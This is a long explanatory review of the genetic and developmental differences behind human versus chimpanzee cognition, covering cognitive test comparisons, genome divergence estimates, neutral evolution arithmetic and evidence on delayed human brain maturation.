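# How many genetic and developmental changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition

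## What has to be explained, and the biology needed to follow it

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. One line of descent led to humans, who now write, do mathematics and live in cities. The other led to chimpanzees and bonobos, which use tools, communicate with gestures and calls, and can learn some symbols from human trainers, but do nothing comparable. Six million years is a short time in evolution, and the human and chimpanzee genomes are still very alike. Since 1975, biologists have been trying to find out which DNA differences reshaped the human brain, and whether a few large changes or many small ones account for most of that reshaping.

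Nobody yet knows how many genetic and developmental changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition. Song, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, still list this among their field's unsolved problems and write that, for any given trait, researchers lack a good way to tell a few changes with large effects from many changes with small ones. The question also interests people who argue about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a sudden jump in AI would be easier to believe in if only a few changes produced the human advance over chimpanzees.

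### Two branches

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* describes it as closer to a chimpanzee than to a human, with no language, no cooking and no habitual walking on two legs. A difference between the living species may therefore have arisen on either branch. As Lancaster (2024) points out in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, comparing only humans and chimpanzees cannot show which changed. Biologists get around this with an outgroup, a species whose line split off earlier. If gorillas and chimpanzees share a feature and humans differ, the change most likely happened on the human branch.

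The chimpanzee branch has been changing too. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable Number of Genes Having Experienced Positive Selection among Great Ape Species*, compared 14,397 genes across six primates, looking for those in which mutations that alter the protein had built up faster than mutations that leave it the same. This is a sign of positive selection, the spread of a variant because its carriers leave more offspring. They found 39 such genes on the human branch and 40 on the chimpanzee branch. An earlier study with older genome data had reported 154 and 233, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable, but humans do not seem to be unusual because more of their protein-coding genes were selected. Chimpanzee anatomy appears to have changed little. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, found only four minor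 changes on the chimpanzee side among more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimb.

### Brains and childhoods

The increase in brain size clearly happened on the human branch. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average brain volume of 1,330 ml for living humans, a little over three times the 405 ml average for chimpanzees. The two oldest skulls that palaeontologists place on the human branch, one about seven million years old and the other about four and a half million, held roughly 300 to 370 ml. These are only two skulls, but both suggest that the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.

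Brain size does not closely match cognitive ability, though. The first stone tools appeared without a matching rise in brain volume, and Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 ml, more than the average today. Tattersall and two co-authors also argue that brains grew larger independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. If so, a single mutation is a poor explanation for the growth. But the number of lineages depends on how researchers sort fossils into species, and these three favour recognising more species than many of their colleagues do.

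Lancaster estimates that the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, a difference of roughly 8 billion.

Humans also grow up slowly, but not at every stage. Women in nomadic foraging societies have their first child at about 19, compared with 10 in gorillas and 15 in orangutans, according to Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026) in *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*. Yet foragers wean their infants at about two and a half, much earlier than apes do. The first permanent molar arrives only at about six, as *The tempo of human childhood* notes, so a human child spends years unable to chew an adult diet and depends on food that others prepare. Cerrito and colleagues think the large brain best explains the slow development, since larger brains take longer to mature. If they are right, the big brain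 and the long childhood don't need separate explanations.

### Toddlers against apes

The larger brain's effect on cognition is harder to measure. The best-known attempt is by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

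The study tested two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead on all tasks by a similar margin. If humans have instead evolved particular skills for learning from others, which Herrmann and colleagues call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the children should lead on social tasks and roughly tie on physical ones. The results fit the second prediction better. The table gives the share of correct responses.

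| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind (following gaze, reading intentions) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

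Social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social half. The social learning scale had only three trials, and in each the participant watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it. The gap fits *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, which describes how humans copy the demonstrator's actions closely, while apes mostly learn what the tool does and work out their own way of using it.

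The tie on causality also averages over large differences between tasks. Children did better on the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise which container held the reward (0.85 against 0.61). Chimpanzees did far better at pulling in a reward with a stick (0.74 against 0.23). The researchers concede that humans may therefore be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

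Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject this whole kind of comparison. They argue that the groups differed not only in species but also in testing location, recruitment, test procedure, age and practice with human gestures. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old. In an older pointing experiment, two apes raised among people did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that the children were shyer than the apes in the test situation, and that earlier work with the same social tasks had found no clear effect of using a human partner instead of another ape. Neither point addresses the children's lifelong practice in human company.

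*The lemur baseline* later compared scores on the battery from chimpanzees, orangutans, two kinds of monkey and three kinds of lemur, and found no reliable difference among the seven species on the social tasks. These tasks probably miss most of chimpanzees' social skill, since chimpanzees did not reliably outscore even mouse lemurs. Researchers also still dispute what apes understand about other minds. Townrow and Krupenye recently reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when their human partner does not know where it is. Tauzin (2025) objected, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, that the bonobos' training for the experiment could explain their behaviour.

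The social learning gap, 0.86 against 0.10, is so wide that some of it is probably real. If it is, genes would only have to account for children who readily absorb what other people know, and culture would produce the rest, such as algebra and cities, over many generations. But a test at two and a half cannot detect abilities that mature later, and a toddler who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical tasks may well go on to surpass it.

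### Letters, genes and chance

A genome is a text written in four chemical letters. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. Here, a gene usually means a stretch of letters that specifies a protein. An enhancer is a stretch outside genes that controls when, where and how strongly a gene is active. Proteins attach to the enhancer, which then contacts the start of its gene, sometimes from far away along the DNA. Many genes have several enhancers for different tissues. A mutation inside a gene can alter the protein everywhere the body uses it, while a mutation in one enhancer can change the gene's activity in the developing brain, for example, without changing it in the liver.

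Mutations are copying errors and other changes in DNA. Song and colleagues put the number of new ones at about 50 per person. *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations*, a study of patients and their parents, found an average of 78 changed letters and nine or ten small insertions or deletions. Even the lower figure, spread over almost 8 billion people, means that each letter of the genome has newly mutated in more than a hundred people alive today, on average. Mutations are therefore plentiful, but what happens to them afterwards varies.

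Most new mutations disappear within a few generations because their carriers happen not to pass them on. A few spread until all, or nearly all, members of the species carry them. Geneticists call this fixation, and a DNA difference that has reached fixation in one species is a fixed difference. In practice, researchers have to pick a cut-off, and Xie and colleagues used 95 percent for humans.

A mutation does not need to be useful to become fixed. Neutral changes, which have no effect on survival or reproduction, do it by luck, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a population has *N* members and therefore 2*N* copies of the genome, and each copy picks up *u* new neutral mutations per generation. The population as a whole gains 2*Nu* of them. A new mutation starts out on one copy among 2*N*, and since only chance is at work, its probability of ending up on all of them is 1/(2*N*). Multiply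 the two:

2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

Neutral differences accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the population size and whether or not the animal is changing in any interesting way. If most mutations are neutral, the figures above imply that about 25 to 40 new letters become fixed per generation, or millions on each branch over six million years. So the total number of differences between two genomes is almost no help in estimating how many of them mattered to the brain.

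### How a cortex forms

The brain begins as a sheet of cells in the embryo that folds into a tube. According to *Deciphering the physiopathology of neurodevelopmental disorders using brain organoids*, the stem cells lining the tube at first only multiply, each dividing into two more stem cells, so the pool doubles with every round. They then become radial glia, the stem cells that produce the neurons of the cortex. Radial glia have long fibres that stretch from the inner surface of the tube to the outer one. They also multiply at first, but later start to divide unequally, with one daughter remaining a stem cell while the other becomes either a neuron or an intermediate cell that can divide again before producing neurons.

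The new neurons migrate outward, guided by the fibres of the radial glia. Neurons of the deep layers form first and those of the upper layers later, until the cortex has six layers. In humans this lasts from about week 7 of pregnancy to somewhere between weeks 20 and 24, according to *Human models for human diseases*. Lancaster calculates that on this schedule a human fetus has to produce almost 3 million extra neurons an hour for 112 days to end up with 8 billion more than another great ape.

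Neurons then form synapses, the contacts through which they signal to one another, in far greater numbers than the adult brain keeps, and later lose the surplus in a process called pruning. Other cells wrap the longer fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals, and this continues into adulthood. Humans are slow at some of these steps, but the slowness is not uniform across primates. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found that primates and mice add and remove excitatory synapses at similar ages after birth, measured in days rather than as a share of lifespan.

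### Three different counts

The number of changes separating human from chimpanzee cognition can refer to changes in DNA, in development, or in how the brain computes, and arguments on the subject often switch between these meanings. A longer period of stem cell division, for example, is a change in development. For computation, the question is whether a human brain carries out some operation that an ape brain does not, or carries out the same operations with more neurons.

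The number of genetic changes need not match the number of developmental changes. Early in development, the stem cells double in number with each round of division. One extra round, with everything else unchanged, would give a cortex with twice as many neurons, which is about the difference between humans and other great apes. This single developmental change could come from one mutation, or from several hundred that each delay the end of the doubling stage by a few minutes. Lancaster thinks a larger starting pool of stem cells likely contributed to human brain evolution, but that does not establish how many mutations produced it. One mutation may also alter more than one developmental process, since several genes that act in the early brain also help shape the skull and face.

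Linking development to computation is harder still. Doubling the number of neurons might only add capacity for the same kind of thinking, or it might push some ability past a threshold, so that a new ability appears without a new brain region or type of neuron. One candidate Lancaster mentions is building sentences that contain other sentences, which no ape has learned to do. The same review finds no brain region or type of neuron that biologists have firmly shown to be unique to humans, which somewhat favours the first possibility but leaves the question open.

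The takeoff argument depends mostly on the third count, but most of the evidence concerns the first, which is itself far from complete. Song and colleagues propose to start from millions of human-specific variants, narrow them to thousands that show signs of selection and have a likely time and place of action, and end with tens that merit detailed experiments in animals and cultured tissue. A finished list would identify the variants that mattered, but it would not show whether they gave the brain a new way of working or only more neurons.

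## How much the two genomes differ: from proteins in 1975 to complete genomes in 2025

In *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975), Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compared the two species by four methods, and each gave about 99 percent identity. Biologists in the early 1970s had expected large molecular differences because humans and chimpanzees look and live so differently. Nobody could yet read long stretches of DNA, so three of the four methods compared proteins, which are chains of amino acids whose order the genes specify.

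*Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012), a set of course notes from Memorial University, goes through King and Wilson's calculations. Other researchers had already published the sequences of 13 proteins in both species. King and Wilson counted 19 differences among the proteins' 2,633 amino acids, or 7.2 per thousand.

King and Wilson had no sequences for another 44 proteins, so they used electrophoresis, in which proteins travel through a gel under an electric field. Replacing an amino acid changes a protein's speed only if it changes the protein's charge, which they estimated about 27 percent of replacements do. For an average protein, the chance that the human and chimpanzee versions travelled at the same speed was 0.52. If replacements fall at random, a protein with *m* of them has a chance of e^(−0.27*m*) of showing no visible change. Setting that equal to 0.52 gives an *m* of about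 2.4. The proteins averaged 293 amino acids, so this comes to 8.2 differences per thousand, close to the direct count. Tests of how antibodies reacted to each species' proteins gave similar results.

The fourth method used DNA itself. Heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule, and strands with mismatched letters separate at a lower temperature. Molecules with one human strand and one chimpanzee strand separated at a temperature about one degree lower than purely human ones, which implied that 1.1 percent of the letters differed.

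Biologists usually find these distances between sibling species, which even specialists can struggle to tell apart. Yet King and Wilson wrote, in a passage quoted by The Scientist, that humans and chimpanzees differ much more than sibling species in their bodies and in how they live. They concluded that the two species' proteins were too similar to explain these differences. They proposed that the important mutations had changed when and how strongly genes are active, and suspected that chromosome rearrangements had caused more of these changes than single-letter mutations in DNA had.

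They had not measured gene regulation in either species, though. They inferred its role by ruling out protein changes, which they had not fully done. At an average of 2.4 differences per protein, a genome with more than 20,000 protein-coding genes has about 50,000 changed amino acids, and the average doesn't show whether a few dozen of those had large effects.

### The first chimpanzee genome

Thirty years later, *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) presented a draft genome from a captive male called Clint. The researchers aligned about 2.4 billion of its letters with the human genome, and 1.23 percent of them differed. Across the whole genome, they estimated 35 million single-letter differences and 5 million insertions and deletions (indels).

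The 35 million differences include letters that vary among humans or among chimpanzees, because the comparison set one human copy of the genome against one chimpanzee copy. The consortium put the share of such letters at 14 to 22 percent, which leaves at most 1.06 percent of the genome's letters, or somewhat under 30 million, as fixed differences between the species.

Most indels are tiny. Nearly half of those the consortium measured precisely involve a single letter, but the roughly 70,000 longer than 80 letters contain 73 percent of the affected DNA. Single-letter differences are seven times as common as indels, but indels cover about 90 million letters in total, more than twice as much of the genome.

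The proteins were about as similar as King and Wilson had estimated. Among 13,454 genes, 29 percent specified exactly the same protein in both species, and the typical protein differed by two amino acids, one change in each lineage. The consortium found that mutations that alter a protein had accumulated at only 23 percent of the rate of silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged because different codons can specify the same amino acid. If silent mutations are neutral, selection removed about 77 percent of the protein-altering ones because they were harmful, and this is the main reason the proteins are so similar.

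### Why 1, 4 and 12 percent can all be correct

When the chimpanzee genome came out in 2005, NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, said that the DNA researchers could compare directly was almost 99 percent identical to ours, and that counting indels lowered this to 96 percent. The 4 percent difference is the 1.23 percent of letters that changed plus the roughly 3 percent that indels add.

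Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published nearly gap-free genomes of the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutans and the siamang, a gibbon. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with another species' genome, a much larger number than the earlier ones. Earlier ape genomes had left out the most repetitive DNA because sequencing machines read short fragments, and nobody can tell where a fragment belongs if thousands of places look the same. Reading longer fragments solved most of this problem. Yoo and colleagues also dated the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, about the same as earlier estimates.

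That range covers several pairs of species, and its upper end comes from gorillas. The figure for humans and chimpanzees is 12.5 to 13.3 percent. Where the two genomes align, about 1.5 percent of letters differ, slightly more than the 2005 estimate.

| Question | Human–chimpanzee answer |
|---|---|
| What share of amino acids differs in the proteins King and Wilson studied? | 0.7 to 0.8% |
| What share of letters differs where the genomes line up? | 1.2% in 2005, about 1.5% in 2025 |
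| What share differs if inserted and deleted letters count too, in the DNA readable in 2005? | about 4% |
| What share of the complete genome has no one-to-one partner? | 12.5 to 13.3% |
| How many separate mutations lie behind the differences? | about 40 million, on the 2005 counts |

Much of the unaligned DNA consists of repeats. Yoo and colleagues found an average of 327 million letters per ape lineage, a tenth of the genome, in regions whose structure had diverged. These regions include the centres of chromosomes and the material near their tips. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas, but not humans, have caps of a repeated 32-letter unit near the ends of many chromosomes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete lineage sorting of segmental duplications defines the human chromosome 2 fusion*, measured caps of 5 million to almost 20 million letters on two of these chromosomes. A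 single cap can therefore contain more than half as many letters as there are single-letter differences between the two genomes. But some unaligned stretches contain genes, including copies that only humans have, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole 12 or 13 percent as junk.

The size of the difference also depends heavily on whether one counts letters or mutations. Martin Neukamm, a chemist, gives an example in The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025). In a stretch of 60 letters, one letter has changed and a single mutation has inserted nine more. The difference is 2 in 60, or 3.3 percent, when counted in mutations, but 10 in 60, or 16.7 percent, when counted in letters. The mutation count is the relevant one for working out how many evolutionary changes were needed.

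### The claim of "15 percent different"

The new figure soon became part of an argument about evolution. Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, said that the genomes were 14.9 percent different and that scientists had misled the public with "1 percent". Salvo's *The “1 Percent” Deception* gets 14.9 percent by adding the highest figure for unaligned DNA, 13.3 percent, to the 1.6 percent of single-letter differences.

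Luskin's objection to the slogan "99 percent identical" has some merit, because the figure holds only for DNA that lines up, and popular accounts often leave that out. Penn State's *Complete genome sequences of six ape species unveiled* (2025), one of the research team's own announcements, also described the differences among apes as greater than originally thought. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne discussed the 15 percent figure in Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), then added an update explaining that it comes from a different method and does not change the apes' family tree.

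But 15 percent is a poor measure of what separates two species, because the same method finds large differences within one species. Two copies of the human genome fail to align over 3.4 percent of their length, according to the science video maker Gutsick Gibbon in *No, a New Paper Did NOT Discover Humans and Chimps*. For chimpanzees the figure is 8 to 9 percent, and for gorillas it is 13.8 percent, more than between a human and a chimpanzee. Yoo and colleagues sequenced one gorilla, so the 13.8 percent is the difference between the genome copies it inherited from its mother and its father.

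An early version of Luskin's article showed the comparisons between species but cropped out those within species. He later restored the full figure and said the missing half was irrelevant to his point that the old 1 percent estimate was wrong. He has also complained, in Mind Matters (2025), that his critics accept the new number but look for ways to call it unimportant. To some extent they do, and they are right to. Yoo and colleagues also warn that alignment software still fails in repetitive regions, so some of the unaligned DNA is not a biological difference.

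Researchers can now check King and Wilson's suspicion about rearranged chromosomes against the same genomes. Yoo and colleagues catalogued 1,140 inversions among the apes, where a piece of chromosome has flipped around. The human branch has about a fifth as many as its length would predict. Humans therefore did not evolve through an unusual amount of rearrangement, though a single inversion could still have mattered a great deal.

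### What chance predicts

Do 35 million single-letter differences need a special explanation? About half of them, 17.5 million, belong to the human line. With 25 years to a generation, six million years is 240,000 generations:

17,500,000 / 240,000 ≈ 73 per generation

Each person is born with between 50 and 78 new single-letter mutations, which appears to closely match the number of changes the genome has accumulated per generation. If so, chance could account for nearly all of the accumulated changes.

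The match is closer than it should be, however, because those mutations are counted across both of a person's copies of the genome, while neutral changes become fixed only at the rate for one copy, 25 to 39 per generation. At that rate, neutral mutations since the split explain only a third to a half of the 73.

The rest comes from variation that already existed in the ancestral population. At any position in the genome, the ancestors of a human copy and a chimpanzee copy were in the same population six million years ago, but probably in two different animals whose copies already differed. As the consortium noted in 2005, the time since two copies last shared an ancestor is the time since the species split plus some additional time within the ancestral population.

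The length of that wait depends on the population's size. Among the 2*N* copies in a population of *N* animals, any two have a chance of 1/(2*N*) of coming from the same parent copy in the generation before. On average they take 2*N* generations to meet. If *u* is again the number of new mutations per copy per generation, and *T* the number of generations since the split, then the neutral prediction for the differences between a human and a chimpanzee copy is

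2*u* × (*T* + 2*N*)

The factor of 2 accounts for mutations accumulating on both branches. Yoo and colleagues estimate *N* for the common ancestor at 198,000. This is an effective size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population with the same amount of random genetic drift, not a head count. With *T* at 240,000 and *u* between 25 and 39, the formula gives 32 to 50 million differences. That range includes both the consortium's total of 35 million and the roughly 45 million that the slightly higher 2025 rate would imply over a genome of 3 billion letters.

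On these figures, the two copies spent an average of 396,000 generations apart within the ancestral species, then 240,000 generations in separate species. About 60 percent of the single-letter differences between a human and a chimpanzee would then come from mutations that happened before the species split. They became differences between the species later, when each lineage lost a different variant.

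The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Yoo and colleagues inferred the population size from the same genomes, using a model that assumes a mutation rate. In 2005 the consortium suggested that the extra wait was only one or two million years, but the new estimate implies nearly ten million. A large ancestral population also leaves a second trace, which can help check which estimate is nearer the truth.

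Gorillas split off first, so human DNA should usually be closest to chimpanzee DNA. But if the human and chimpanzee copies of some stretch had not yet met by the time one follows them back to the gorilla split, all three copies are in one population and any two of them may meet first. In two cases out of three the "wrong" pair does. Geneticists call this incomplete lineage sorting. Its expected frequency is

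⅔ × e^(−*t*/2*N*)

where *t* is the number of generations between the two splits. Yoo and colleagues date the gorilla split to 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, which makes *t* about 194,000. The formula then gives 41 percent, and they found 39.5 percent (leaving out the sex chromosomes). An extra wait of one and a half million years, with the same dates, would give about 3 percent. So across a large part of the genome humans are closer to gorillas than to chimpanzees, or chimpanzees are closer to gorillas than to humans, and a small ancestral population would make this very hard to explain.

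### What the differences look like

If mutation and chance produced most of the differences, they should be more common where mutations are more frequent. The 2005 genome shows two patterns that fit this well and have nothing to do with what would be useful to a human or a chimpanzee. The letter C mutates unusually easily when a G follows it, and such pairs account for a quarter of all single-letter differences, although they make up only 2.1 percent of the letters that the consortium aligned. The Y chromosome, which passes only through males, differs by 1.9 percent between the species, while the X chromosome, which spends most of its time in females, differs by 0.94 percent. Sperm-producing cells go through five or six times as many divisions as egg-producing cells, so they have more chances to make copying errors.

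Even a conspicuous difference may have spread by luck. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24, because two ancestral chromosomes joined end to end to form human chromosome 2. Yang and colleagues found the same structure at the junction in all 94 human copies they examined, so the fusion appears to be fixed. A recent selective sweep, the rapid rise of one favoured variant, should have left people with unusually similar DNA around the fusion, but their DNA there is not unusually similar. A sweep several million years ago would have left no such trace by now, and some estimates of the fusion's age are that old, so an old advantage can't be ruled out. When the team cut the junction out of human neural stem cells, the activity of some genes changed, so the fusion may have some effect, but it does not look like a cause of human cognition.

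The same caution applies to the whole genome. The neutral prediction covers almost 20 million differences, so it cannot show that only a few were useful. Ten thousand favourable mutations would be less than 0.1% of the 17.5 million on the human line. Selection could also act on the many variants already present in the ancestral population, and the two lines could keep different ones.

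## Slow growth as an explanation: neoteny from 1977 to the molecular clocks of the 2020s

Two years after King and Wilson proposed that changes in gene regulation separate humans from chimpanzees, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested what those changes might have done. In *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977), he revived an older idea that humans evolved largely by developing more slowly. A species shows neoteny when it keeps its ancestor's juvenile features for longer, or into adulthood. With its flat face, small jaws and rounded skull, a young chimpanzee looks more like an adult human than an adult chimpanzee does.

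The idea appeals to people who suspect that a few changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition, because many features could follow from one delay. A mutation that slowed development as a whole would alter the face, teeth and brain together. It would also lengthen the period when experience can easily reshape the brain's connections, so a child could learn more from other people. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* still attributes the longer development of the human brain after birth partly to a few regulatory events.

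The anatomist Louis Bolk had earlier proposed that a single delay affected the entire human body, an idea that has since been abandoned. Somel, Franz and colleagues (2009) write in *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain* that skeletal comparisons support neoteny for some human features, such as small jaws, but not for all. They attribute the large human brain to fast growth soon after birth, not to a longer period of growth. Miller, Duka and colleagues (2012), in *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution*, describe the same growth as a fetal rate that continues through the first year. Since this growth can accurately be called either fast or slow to leave a fetal stage, the label "neoteny" is not much help until someone measures the timing of particular processes.

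### Which genes run late

Somel and colleagues measured the activity of 7,958 genes in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in reasoning and social behaviour. They judged how active each gene was by the amount of RNA copied from it, using tissue from 39 humans, 14 chimpanzees and 9 rhesus macaques of different ages. In humans, the activity of 71 percent of the genes changed with age. For each gene, they then tested whether shifting the human curve of activity against age earlier or later made it fit the chimpanzee curve better, and used the macaques to work out which of the two species had changed.

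Of 3,075 genes active in all three species, the team could confidently place only 299 in one of four groups: delayed in humans, accelerated in humans, delayed in chimpanzees or accelerated in chimpanzees. Genes delayed in humans made up 38 percent of the 299, and each of the other groups made up 15 to 25 percent. A second set of samples, from a neighbouring region in nine individuals of each species, also showed an excess of human delays.

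That 38 percent is about 114 genes, or roughly 4 percent of those tested. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many real shifts in simulations. Somel and colleagues also used the simulations to rule out a delay affecting every gene in the tissue, and some human genes are even ahead of the chimpanzee schedule.

Several of the same researchers then looked for groups of genes that had shifted together. *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques* (Liu, Somel and colleagues, 2012) used prefrontal samples from 23 humans, 12 chimpanzees and 26 macaques, and samples from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, mostly from the same individuals. In the prefrontal cortex, the expression of 702 genes changed with age in a way unique to humans, compared with 55 genes for chimpanzees. In the cerebellum, the numbers were 260 and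 82.

The most striking group contained 184 genes, many of them involved in signalling at synapses. Their activity peaked at about five years of age in humans, but within the first year in chimpanzees and macaques. To find out whether the human pattern was new or just late, Liu and colleagues added tissue from six macaque fetuses. They found that the rise that takes five years after birth in humans happens in the last months before birth in macaques, so humans seem to have kept an old pattern but shifted it to after birth.

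Humans reach most developmental stages later than chimpanzees, so a late peak is only remarkable if these genes lag more than the rest. Across all the genes that changed with age, the human delay was about as long as expected given how much later humans get their teeth and reach sexual maturity. The 184 synaptic genes and two of the other four groups with human-specific timing lagged significantly further. None of these three groups showed an equivalent extra delay in the cerebellum.

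Liu and colleagues also found a possible shared regulator of the 184 genes. The DNA near these genes has unusually many binding sites for four regulatory proteins, and one of these, MEF2A, acts upstream of the other three. A delay in MEF2A's activity might therefore delay many synaptic genes. This is about as close as the gene-activity studies come to Gould's single delay, but the evidence is a match between gene-activity curves and binding sites. Liu and colleagues did not shift MEF2A's timing to test whether the timing of the other genes changed too. They also reported signs of selection near the MEF2A gene that would date the change to after the split from Neanderthals, although Song and colleagues list the timing of Neanderthal brain maturation as unknown.

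### Synapses and myelin

Gene activity is an indirect measure of how many synapses a brain has. Liu and colleagues tried counting synapses under an electron microscope, but they got reliable numbers from chimpanzee tissue only for the first year of life. Those counts rose steeply soon after birth, as in macaques, but they don't show when synapse numbers peaked.

Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*, reached a different answer with 18 chimpanzees aged from birth to 41 years. They stained four regions of the cortex for synaptophysin, a protein on the sending side of synapses, and counted the stained spots. Synapse density peaked at about three years, stayed there until five, and fell to nearly adult levels at around ten. Macaques peak at three months and humans at about five years, so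 chimpanzees are much closer to humans than to macaques on this measure.

Dendrites, the branches of a neuron that receive signals, also developed in the same order in chimpanzees as in humans. In infant chimpanzees, neurons in the prefrontal cortex had dendrites 22 percent shorter than those in the other three regions, with 44 percent fewer spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. By adulthood, the prefrontal neurons had the most elaborate dendrites of the four regions. Macaques don't show this late start. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that much of the long, plastic childhood existed before the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

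This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result from Liu and colleagues, who also measured synaptophysin and found that it peaked in chimpanzees within the first year. Bianchi and colleagues point out that the earlier study of gene activity had only three chimpanzees between the age of one and adulthood, the ages that matter most. Their own sample covers those ages better, but six of their animals were newborns and five were ten or older, leaving only about seven for the rest of childhood. The fitted curve for the prefrontal cortex, the region in dispute, also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The later chimpanzee peak seems more likely to be right, but data from a few more juvenile brains, which are rare, could change that.

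The species differ more clearly in later development. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted spines in people aged from newborn to 91. Children had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite as adults. On the neurons that connect one part of the cortex to another, density was highest between two and a half and seven years, and pruning continued until about 30. Most researchers had assumed that pruning ended around puberty, but the work behind that assumption included only one brain from a person aged between 15 and 32. Petanjek and colleagues studied only human brains, however, and relied on other researchers' comparisons with nonhuman primates to call the pattern neoteny.

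Miller and colleagues measured the length of myelinated fibres in four cortical regions of 24 human and 20 chimpanzee brains, and expressed it as a share of the adult level. Human newborns and infants had less than 2 percent of the adult level, and adolescents and young adults had about 60 percent. Chimpanzees had about 20 percent in infancy and 96 percent in adolescence. Myelination continued until the end of the third decade in humans, but in chimpanzees it was complete in most regions by about sexual maturity.

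| | Humans | Chimpanzees | Macaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual maturity (Liu and colleagues) | 13–14 years | 8–9 years | 3.5–4.5 years |
| Peak activity of 184 synaptic genes (Liu and colleagues) | 5 years | under 1 year | under 1 year |
| Peak synapse density (Bianchi and colleagues, partly from earlier studies) | about 5 years | 3–5 years | 3 months |
| End of pruning (Petanjek and colleagues for humans, Bianchi and colleagues for the others) | about 30 years | about 10 years | end of adolescence |
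| End of most cortical myelination (Miller and colleagues) | late twenties | about sexual maturity | about puberty |

These figures allow a rough check on whether one uniform slowdown would be enough. Humans take about 1.6 times as long as chimpanzees to reach sexual maturity. Stretching the chimpanzee synapse peak by the same factor puts it between about five and eight years, so a uniform slowdown is enough to explain a human peak at five. It doesn't explain pruning, where 30 years in humans against 10 in chimpanzees is a factor of three, though the two numbers come from different methods. Myelination doesn't fit either, because so much of it happens after puberty in humans. The last stages of development seem to have lengthened more than the earlier ones.

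Comparisons with macaques cannot show how much of this slowing happened on the human branch, because it could have begun in an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. In *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* (2025), brain scans showed cortical regions maturing in the same order in humans and macaques, but over a much longer period in humans. *Evolution and transition of expression trajectory during human brain development* (2020) found more delayed than accelerated human genes in all five brain regions it covered. Both results fit the idea of slow human development.

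### Clocks inside the cell

A neuron could mature slowly because a slowly maturing body affects it, for example through hormones, or because something inside the cell sets the pace. Researchers can distinguish these causes by growing neurons of different species in the same surroundings.

Marchetto, Hrvoj-Mihic and colleagues (2019), in *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells*, turned skin cells into stem cells, then turned those into the cells that produce neurons. They mixed human and chimpanzee cells in equal numbers and injected them into the brains of newborn mice. Chimpanzee dendrites lengthened by the second week and then grew little. Human dendrites began lengthening at four weeks, had overtaken the chimpanzee dendrites by eight weeks, and were still growing at 19 weeks, when the experiment ended.

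Neurons grown in dishes showed a similar pattern, with chimpanzee and bonobo neurons firing more than human ones in the first two weeks and human neurons firing more by weeks five and six. Since the grafted cells shared a mouse brain, the difference between them must have come largely from inside the cells. But the grafts used cell lines from only two humans and two chimpanzees, and some features of the dendrites were not delayed in the human cells.

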